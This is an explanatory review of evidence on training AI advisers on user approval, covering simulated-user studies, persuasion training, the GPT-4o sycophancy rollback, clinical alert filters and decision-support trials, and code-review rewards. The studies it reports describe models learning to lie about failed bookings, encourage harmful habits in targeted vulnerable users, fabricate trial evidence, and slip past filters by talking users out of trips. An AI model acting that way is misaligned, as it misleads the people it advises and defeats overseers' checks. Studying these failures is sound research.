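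During training, the code cut each passage the model read to under 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The model had little to gain from trying to answer correctly, and when Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, it ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, so the two no longer conflicted. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the new model and prompts, correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up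 as well as on what the reward model could see.

This null result covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real judges can't read everything either. That is reasonable, but they didn't mention it in their paper. A judge who reads a fifth of a passage also has more information than a reward model that is given none of it. But the repaired reward model was given the whole passage every time, so it was better informed than most busy people would be.

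This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the reward came from running the program. Even so, the training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited how long a program could be, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The models trained on correctness show that the training code could improve accuracy when that was what the reward measured. It isn't clear how the question-answering model became more accurate if most of its passages lacked the answer.

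The two papers support the claim that training on approval teaches a model to mislead when the judge can't assess the truth and the model can't easily get better at finding it. When the judge and the model both have the information they need, the same kind of training can make the model more accurate. An adviser's users often can't assess the truth, since they wouldn't need advice if they could do so easily.

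### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that user feedback has already caused this in real products. A model usually has no information about the paid judge who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average judge. With users, it can adapt to what each one reveals in the conversation.

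Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs. They also gave some evidence that training on human preferences contributes to this, but it was unclear how much. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the process.

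| Conversation | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Can't see that the booking failed | To claim that it succeeded |
| Advice on a risky act | Is undecided, and is pleased after doing it | To leave out the harms |
| Politics | Hints at an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

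The model mostly behaved well at the start but learned these habits within a few rounds. They cover sycophancy, harmful persuasion and omission. The booking example shows why the timing of feedback matters. The user gives a thumbs-up when falsely told that the ticket is booked, whereas feedback collected after the user had tried to travel would have penalised the lie.

Most people wouldn't approve of a therapist encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also trained the model with a mixed population of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to give everyone else sound advice, using the personal background in the conversation to distinguish the two groups. The researchers had described the vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when they left that description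 out.

A model trained on approval can gain by treating even a small minority of users differently. Suppose 2 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only for encouragement and the other 98 only for sound advice. A model would get 2 thumbs-ups by encouraging everybody and 98 by giving everybody sound advice, but it would get all 100 by telling the two groups apart and giving each the response it rewards. The 2 vulnerable users barely affect the average, so a developer who looks only at that would see a small improvement.

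Standard tests didn't detect the problem either. Models that had learned from easily exploited users often scored no worse than the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were easily exploited, the scores didn't differ. These tests use general questions, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

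- They mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, which could make a developer wrongly think the problem was solved.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the adviser behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

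The filter's failure is relevant to any plan to keep an acceptance reward and screen out its side effects. Training still rewarded the model for avoiding the user's disappointment, so the model learned a way to do this that the filter didn't detect. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

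The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would reward. They also call the risky-act set-up unrealistic. The experiment can therefore show that a model will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers found no stronger effect when they rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten turns, but they attributed this to unstable training.

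### Rewarding persuasion alone

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) used newer models and a reward based more purely on persuasion. The trained model plays the prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. Another language model plays the juror and gives a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The reward is how far that probability rises, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The defendant's actual guilt doesn't affect the reward.

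The researchers can count fabrications because any evidence not on the fixed list is invented. They also instructed the model to be honest about what it presented.

A stubborn juror starts at 10%, so the largest possible increase in probability is 0.9. The smaller of the two main models raised the probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps. The larger model's average increase rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Over the same period, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Training against a neutral juror, who starts at 50%, led to fabrication in 73% of games, compared with almost all games for the stubborn juror.

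The juror was very unlike the rational listener in Bayesian persuasion. If a rational listener starts with the right probability and knows the adviser's policy, their later beliefs must average to that probability, as the surgery patients' beliefs do at 30%. If the chance of guilt was 10%, such a juror would still average 10% after the speeches, not 96%. Many of the defendants may well have been guilty, so part of the increase could be justified, but the juror seems more like the patients who trust the adviser blindly.

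Across 8,800 games, logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, but so were inventing evidence, misrepresenting evidence and telling the juror what to believe. The reward did not depend on which of these methods a model used. Fabrication also carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on, in which they advised a patient on nutrition or persuaded a buyer to view a house.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise their own invented claims. They asked the model whether each claim was true, either as a plain question or in the middle of the trial. They counted a claim as deception if the model had used it but called it false, and as hallucination if the model called it true. They found both. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, yet the models became worse at recognising them. The models also made more mistakes when asked in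 the role of prosecutor. A developer therefore can't rely on asking the adviser whether its own claims are true.

The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- **Instructions and examples.** A list of forbidden tactics reduced their use by 6 to 14% before training, and honest examples reduced it further. Most of the benefit faded once training for persuasion began. In some cases the model's written reasoning correctly identified a tactic as forbidden, and the model then used it anyway.
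- **Learning to spot fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at this, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as before.
- **A penalty.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic in a game reduced their use by 55 to 57%, or by 60 to 72% for models that had first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model. The models also became less persuasive than those without a penalty.

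The penalty worked best, but it reduced pressure tactics more than false or distorted evidence. One reason may be that it counts each type of tactic only once per game, so repeated fabrications add nothing to the penalty. The same language model also played the juror, imposed the penalty and counted the remaining violations, so some of the apparent improvement may be violations it missed. More fundamentally, the penalty adds some ground truth to the reward by comparing what the prosecutor says with the list of evidence, which is much harder to do in cases where no such list exists.

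This experiment rewards persuasion, which is harsher than rewarding approval. People who approve of advice may do so partly because it is right, whereas the prosecutor gets the same reward for convicting an innocent defendant as a guilty one. The results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what training on thumbs-up data would produce. The listeners were simulated, and the two main models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. This shows that stronger models can behave this way, but not that a reward for persuasion was the cause.

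Counting fabrications also misses *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how an assistant's tactics affected people's decisions in a marketplace task. After the assistant was trained on human feedback, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, and paltering overtook unverified claims as the most damaging tactic, though vague wording became less misleading. A drug adviser could palter by accurately reporting that most patients tolerate a combination, without mentioning that this patient has failing kidneys.

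### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

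OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on 2 May, it said that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, together with the other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

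User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, and their ratings and usage looked good. The company's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. If training on thumbs-up data had made the model too agreeable, more user ratings were a poor way to detect the problem.

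Unlike the simulations, this case involved real users, but it doesn't isolate a cause. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and it called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't say how sycophantic the model would have been without the thumbs-up reward. The episode also doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is useless, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

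One remedy OpenAI announced was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Like a reward for continued use, this helps only if users find out that the advice was bad.

### Do users notice, and what does it cost them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is in personal advice. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

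The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants read a conflict and either a flattering or a more critical AI response, and answered as if the conflict were their own. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic version | Written conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
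| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who rewarded any of these reactions would be rewarding flattery. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, though that setup is closer to normal use. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not their later behavior. Such disputes also have no firm ground truth, since a forum's verdict is only strangers' opinion, and nobody independently judged the conflicts participants brought themselves.

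In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with a measurable result, in which 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to improve two prediction models, each with four planted errors. For one model, each student used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions, and for the other, a chatbot that corrected them. The two chatbots behaved similarly when the student had no misconceptions.

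With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed bad advice more often and built significantly worse prediction models. They rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample was small, and novices are probably easier to mislead than experts. Whether a chatbot was sycophantic depended on its instructions, so the study measures how sycophancy affects users, not what causes it. Still, unlike most users, these students had used both versions and could see how well their prediction models performed, yet a developer relying on their ratings would have had no reason to choose the chatbot that helped them more.

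## What does the evidence from medicine show?

Hospital record systems log whether a doctor acts on a warning or dismisses it, and several teams have trained models on these logs. The models decide which existing warnings doctors see, so the distortion to look for is the hiding of warnings that doctors should have seen. Newer studies give clinicians advice from language models, then compare the clinicians' opinion of it with other doctors' judgement, laboratory tests and the patients' health.

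### Hiding the reminders that doctors ignore

At NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, the number of different alerts that could interrupt clinicians rose from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) describe SmartCDS, a filter they built there to reduce alerts. They started with a reminder that a patient was due for a shingles vaccination. In December 2018, clinicians ordered the vaccine after only about 6% of these reminders.

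Every day, SmartCDS went through the following steps:

1. It added the previous day's reminders to a record that went back to January 2017 and covered 780 clinicians.
2. It labelled a reminder as a success if the clinician had interacted with it or ordered the vaccine.
3. It retrained a model to predict this label from the clinician's role, specialty and past responses, and from the patient's demographics and history.
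4. It set a threshold that half of the reminders in a separate set of past cases fell below.
5. It scored the next day's scheduled appointments and hid the reminder wherever the score was below the threshold, except at a patient's first primary care visit.

This label is even further from ground truth than acceptance. Opening the vaccine order form counted as interacting with the reminder, but so did overriding it, postponing it or recording that the patient had declined. Clinicians interacted with the reminder in 16% of visits and ordered the vaccine in about 5%. The label did not depend on whether the patient would benefit from the vaccine.

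The clinician's history had the most weight in the model's decisions. Some clinicians had never responded to the reminder, while others had responded up to 92% of the time. SmartCDS could show the reminder for one patient and hide it for another with the same need, because they had different doctors.

Chen and colleagues first tested the model on past data. Clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 reminders it ranked lowest, and the team estimated that hiding the lower half would lose about 1% of vaccine orders. They then ran a six-week pilot, turning the filter on and off in alternate weeks. SmartCDS hid 43.67% of potential reminders.

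| Weekly average | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reminders shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 |
| Reminders that clinicians interacted with | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 |

Clinicians saw 42% fewer reminders but ordered almost as many vaccines. The small falls in orders and interactions weren't statistically significant. But the pilot had only three weeks under each condition, and a rough calculation from the weekly figures doesn't rule out a fall in orders of more than 10%.

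Nobody can observe how a clinician would have responded to a reminder that never appeared. This is a problem of *selective labels*, in which outcomes are available only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. The weeks with the filter off partly solve it by showing how many vaccines clinicians order without the filter. A hospital that left the filter on permanently would lose this comparison and would retrain the model on data that the filter had shaped. If a hidden reminder counts as ignored when no vaccine is ordered, hiding a clinician's reminders will make that clinician look more likely to ignore them.

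There is still a sensible argument for SmartCDS. A reminder that a clinician is certain to ignore takes up attention without leading to a vaccination, so hiding it does no harm, even if the reminder is correct. This argument assumes that the clinician's behaviour is fixed.

### Other filters and other uses of acceptance

Chen and colleagues believe SmartCDS was the first filter of this kind to go into use. Two similar filters had been tested only on past data when their developers described them. The accuracy figure in the table is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen warning that got a positive response higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

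| | SmartCDS | Filter for duplicate tests | Filter for drug warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | New York | Eight hospitals in the Partners HealthCare system | A teaching hospital in Taiwan |
| What the warning is about | Vaccination due | Laboratory test already ordered | Possible error in a prescription |
| Warnings in the data | 695,311 | 60,399 | 6,453 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Use | Six-week pilot | Past data only | Past data only |

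The filter for duplicate tests is the easiest to defend. Clinicians were less likely to cancel a repeat test if the patient's previous result had been abnormal, which is often a good reason to repeat it. Their responses therefore contained some medical information. Mistakes would also have had minor consequences, since the filter could have prevented more than 1,900 alerts while leading to fewer than 200 extra tests.

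In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained several models to predict whether a physician would accept a warning about a prescription. The inputs included the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity, but nothing about what happened to the patient. Physicians had accepted about 18% of the warnings that the best model predicted they would reject. Poly and colleagues suggest hiding the warnings that a physician would probably reject, or showing them less intrusively, and sending each physician a weekly email about all of them. The email would preserve some of the information, but many patients would start taking the drug before it arrived.

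Acceptance can also be used to evaluate a system that doesn't learn from it. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted 56.55% of the recommendations from MedGuard, which uses machine learning to find prescriptions that don't match the patient's recorded diagnoses. Accepting a recommendation could mean changing the prescription or adding a diagnosis that was missing from the record. Adding a diagnosis may be a useful correction or just the quickest way to clear the alert, and the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

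Clinicians can also respond differently to the same advice depending on how many other reminders they receive. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. If that pattern held throughout, a reminder shown with four others would be about a quarter as likely to be accepted as one shown alone ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). A model trained on these responses would partly be learning how many other reminders were on the screen.

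### Were the overridden warnings wrong?

A filter trained on overrides treats a dismissed warning as a bad one. Experts have tested this assumption by reviewing patients' records to see whether each override was medically justified.

At one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs over three years. Across the types of warning they examined, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate and 40% inappropriate, but these proportions varied greatly from type to type.

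| Type of warning | Overrides judged appropriate | Warnings that clinicians should have heeded, per 100 overrides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 2 |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% | 3.5 |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 82.5% | 17.5 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% | 73.6 |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2.2% | 97.8 |

Suppose a filter learns from 100 overridden duplicate-drug warnings and 100 overridden kidney warnings. All 200 have the same label, so nothing in the labels would lead the filter to hide one kind and keep the other. Hiding them all would remove 2 duplicate-drug warnings and about 98 kidney warnings that clinicians should have heeded.

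Developers can't solve this with a permanent list of good and bad warning types. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode 97% of kidney warnings, but there they were usually right. About half of these overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the warnings were mostly unimportant. The hospital had recently replaced its own carefully adjusted warnings with those of a commercial system. A high override rate can mean either that a warning is useless or that clinicians are neglecting an important one.

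Clinicians in these units overrode 88.5% of warnings in five categories between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Reviewers who didn't know these verdicts then looked for harm in the patients who received the drug. They found a possible or definite injury from the drug after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were still about six times as high after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

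This shows that the reviewers' verdicts contained information about harm that the overrides alone didn't. It doesn't prove that heeding the warnings would have prevented the injuries. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possibly due to the drug, and 36 were changes in the heart's electrical activity, which can be dangerous but often cause no symptoms.

A filter that hid every warning in these units would match the clinicians' responses 88.5% of the time. Predicting those responses more accurately wouldn't help, because they are the wrong label to train on. Out of 1,000 overridden warnings like those the pharmacists reviewed, about 184 deserved attention, and a perfect model of clinicians' behaviour would hide all 1,000. A perfect model of the pharmacists' verdicts would keep the 184 and hide the rest.

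In the short term, the 184 patients would have received the drug anyway, since their clinicians dismissed the warnings. But with the 816 pointless warnings gone, the clinicians might well have paid more attention to the rest, and a hospital that can see which good warnings its staff ignore can try to change how they respond.

### Penda Health's adviser

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, took this approach with AI Consult, a language-model adviser described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The clinics' staff are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. As they fill in a patient's record, the software sends it to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red rating. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red interrupts the clinician,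 who has to acknowledge the advice but doesn't have to follow it.

There is no evidence that anyone trained this tool or the Nigerian one described below on acceptance. Both used general language models with written instructions. Penda adjusted its instructions after hearing from clinicians, partly to reduce unnecessary alerts, but didn't fine-tune the model. The studies therefore can't show how rewarding acceptance affects an adviser. They do test whether users' approval is a good guide to benefit, as a developer who rewards approval has to assume.

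In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran on live cases with its output hidden. In the first month, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red rating, so clinicians who could see the advice were mostly not acting on it. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. It then coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red rating fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. A filter trained on the first month's responses would have learned to hide many of the alerts that clinicians later acted on.

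Penda still used a form of acceptance as its main measure of progress. A clinician could clear a red rating by changing the treatment or by writing a fuller justification in the record. The alerts were informative, since independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment rating and 34% of those that ended with green. But the staff were learning to get better ratings from a language model whose only input was what they had written, and their notes became longer.

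The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the AI Consult tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and 94.5% of the tool's responses that clinicians rated got a thumbs-up. However, they rated only one response in eight, and over a third of those with access to the tool didn't answer the survey.

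Approval and expert ratings therefore both indicated that the tool helped. But when two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. The doctors also saw only the written record, which the tool was designed to improve. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the records instead, the apparent reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%, compared with 13% under the doctors' ratings. They acknowledge that this could reflect Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, since clinicians with the tool had been writing notes that a similar model would check. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

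Patients' own reports were less clear. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had these reports for fewer than 40% of patients.

Patients' behaviour could even be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients were happier when they got the medicine they expected. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the explanation is right, a clinic that took returning patients as a sign of good care would reward inappropriate prescriptions.

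### A trial that measured treatment failure

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger trial that measured patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, decided which cases counted as failures.

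Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The raw comparison is therefore unfair if some clinics see sicker patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

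The trial also didn't show that the earlier expert ratings were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for advice that clinicians can ignore. If the 13% reduction in rated treatment errors had carried over completely to patients, treatment failure would have fallen from 2.0% to about 1.74%. A study would need about 130,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, using the standard formula and the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

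Expert ratings improved in this trial too. Among 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. But direct measures of treatment mostly showed no difference. The tool didn't significantly change whether patients got the right antibiotics, whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure, or whether malnourished children received a referral. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate effects. Patients were equally satisfied whether or not the clinician had the tool.

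The trial also directly tests acceptance as a label. The panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and didn't follow it in 232. Even if clinicians rejected all 82 pieces of advice that the panel rated lower, at least 150 of the 232 rejections, or about 65%, would teach a model to withhold advice that the panel considered sound.

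### The same care plans, judged in different ways

The trial measured outcomes that are rare and depend on many things besides the advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, instead had several kinds of judge assess the same advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

Twenty-one community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, so the model's advice couldn't hurt anyone. Later, the physician rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. Academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the notes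 for 59 of them.

The health workers took the advice seriously. They changed the prescription for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%.

| Who or what judged the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Health workers | It helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | 15.8 percentage points fewer plans with an error |
| On-site physicians, the same 59 patients | 3.6 points fewer, not significant |
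| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 0.9 points fewer, not significant |
| Laboratory tests | No significant change in the number of missed cases |

A developer who judged the tool by the health workers' approval would have thought it nearly perfect. The workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of those who answered the question at the end of the study agreed that it sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues think workers may have reported so few errors during visits because they had to write an explanation for each one, which took longer than approving. An adviser trained on these reports would have had almost no record of its mistakes.

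The on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty of room for improvement. They noticed slightly fewer missing drugs (down 2.5 percentage points) and missing instructions to patients (down 2.2 points). But the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Their ratings for the full group of 450 are precise enough to make it unlikely that the share of plans with an error fell by more than about 4 points.

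The laboratory results were also mixed. Health workers had been ordering malaria tests for more than half of patients, although under 3% had the disease, and the advice led them to drop some of the unnecessary tests. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, one of which was positive. When the researchers tested everyone with relevant symptoms, about 11% had anaemia, so the added tests were positive less often. Health workers also added 15 tests for urinary tract infection, one of which was positive. These tests are cheap, and finding even one more case might be worth the cost, but the advice wasn't good at identifying the patients who needed them.

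In one case, the model's advice was right but had a bad effect. The advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan, and the patient did have malaria. A record of whether the plan changed after the advice would show that it changed, but not that it got worse.

### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

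Abaluck and colleagues compared each of the model's recommendations, 3.8 per patient, with the on-site physician's plan. Following them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's in 53% of cases and taken it further away in 35%, with the rest unclear. The average counts they report can be used to calculate how often health workers followed each kind of recommendation.

| Recommendations about | Followed when closer to the physician's plan | Followed when further from it |
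|---|---:|---:|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Across all recommendations, the two rates are almost equal, so the health workers' choices were an even poorer guide than the choices of adviser B's users in the earlier example.

How well acceptance indicates good advice depends heavily on the type of recommendation. Health workers were three times as likely to follow good suggestions about what to tell the patient as bad ones, so acceptance might be a usable signal for that kind of advice. For laboratory tests, acceptance was almost useless as a signal. Health workers also followed recommendations about tests more often than those about what to tell the patient, so rewarding an adviser for acceptance would encourage it to recommend more tests, even though these recommendations were the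 most likely to move the plan away from the physician's.

The physician's plan only approximates ground truth. Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5, to classify the recommendations and decide whether health workers had followed them. The plans may also have differed partly because the patient told the health worker and the physician different things. When the researchers gave the advising model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

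### Which doctors were right?

The disagreement between the academic and on-site physicians is hard to interpret, partly because the 59 patients aren't typical. The researchers chose them because the on-site physician had considered the original plan especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions. With so few patients, the confidence intervals for the two groups of doctors also overlap, so the real disagreement may be smaller than the difference between 15.8 and 3.6 points.

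Hostility to AI doesn't seem to explain the on-site physicians' lower opinion. When they guessed which plan the model had influenced, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought it was the assisted one. Taking their guesses into account barely changed the results.

The on-site physicians had examined the patients, while the academic physicians had only the notes. Better notes can make the same care look better, which is also a concern with the ratings in Kenya. The academic physicians had four more years of specialist training, though, and may have recognised benefits that the on-site physicians missed. Both groups gave only opinions, and the study didn't follow patients to measure their later health.

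Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's advice changed how health workers dealt with them, and the academic physicians valued these changes much more than the on-site physicians did. The on-site physicians may have expected that patients who had come about something else wouldn't keep taking the drugs, or they may have underestimated the long-term risk. The two-week follow-up in the Kenyan trial couldn't have settled the disagreement either, because the strokes and heart attacks that blood pressure treatment prevents would mostly have happened years later.

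## What does the evidence from code review show?

It can take years to learn whether medical advice was right, but a programmer can often run code and see whether it works. Ground truth should therefore be easier to get in code review than in a hospital, though acceptance is even easier to record. Several companies have published how they use records of which suggestions programmers accept, and one has described how its model exploited those records. Others have trained AI reviewers on known bugs instead.

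### Rewarding accepted suggestions

The clearest published example of rewarding a model for acceptance is Cursor's formula for Tab, its code-suggestion model. A suggestion with acceptance probability $p$ earns $p - 0.25$ on average. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it can lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that a model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

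If both models had the same opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many from the new model as from the old one, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. The main effect was that Tab made fewer suggestions, so users rejected fewer. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejections would drop from 70 to 49.

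That is a reasonable goal for Tab, because it predicts what the programmer wants to do next, and the programmer is the best judge of that. Acceptance is therefore close to ground truth about whether the prediction was right, though not about whether the code works. A code reviewer, by contrast, should point out problems that the programmer hasn't noticed or would rather not deal with.

Suppose a reviewer that used Tab's formula had found two problems. One looks like a security flaw, and the reviewer is 90% likely to be right about it, but the fix would take a day and there is only a 15% chance that the programmer will accept the warning. The other is a badly named variable, and programmers accept 60% of such remarks.

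| Comment | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Security flaw | 15% | 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10 | Withheld |
| Badly named variable | 60% | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | Shown |

Better evidence of the flaw wouldn't change this unless it also made the programmer more willing to fix it.

### How Cursor improved Bugbot

Cursor also makes a reviewer, Bugbot, which looks for logic errors, performance problems and security holes in proposed changes. Cursor mainly measures Bugbot's success by its *resolution rate*, the share of reported bugs that programmers fix before merging the change into the main code. A language model reads the final code and decides whether the programmer fixed each reported bug.

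Having the judge decide whether the programmer acted on a report is better than counting clicks on "resolved" or checking whether a line has changed, but it doesn't establish that the report was right. If a plausible false warning leads the programmer to add a needless check, the report still counts as resolved.

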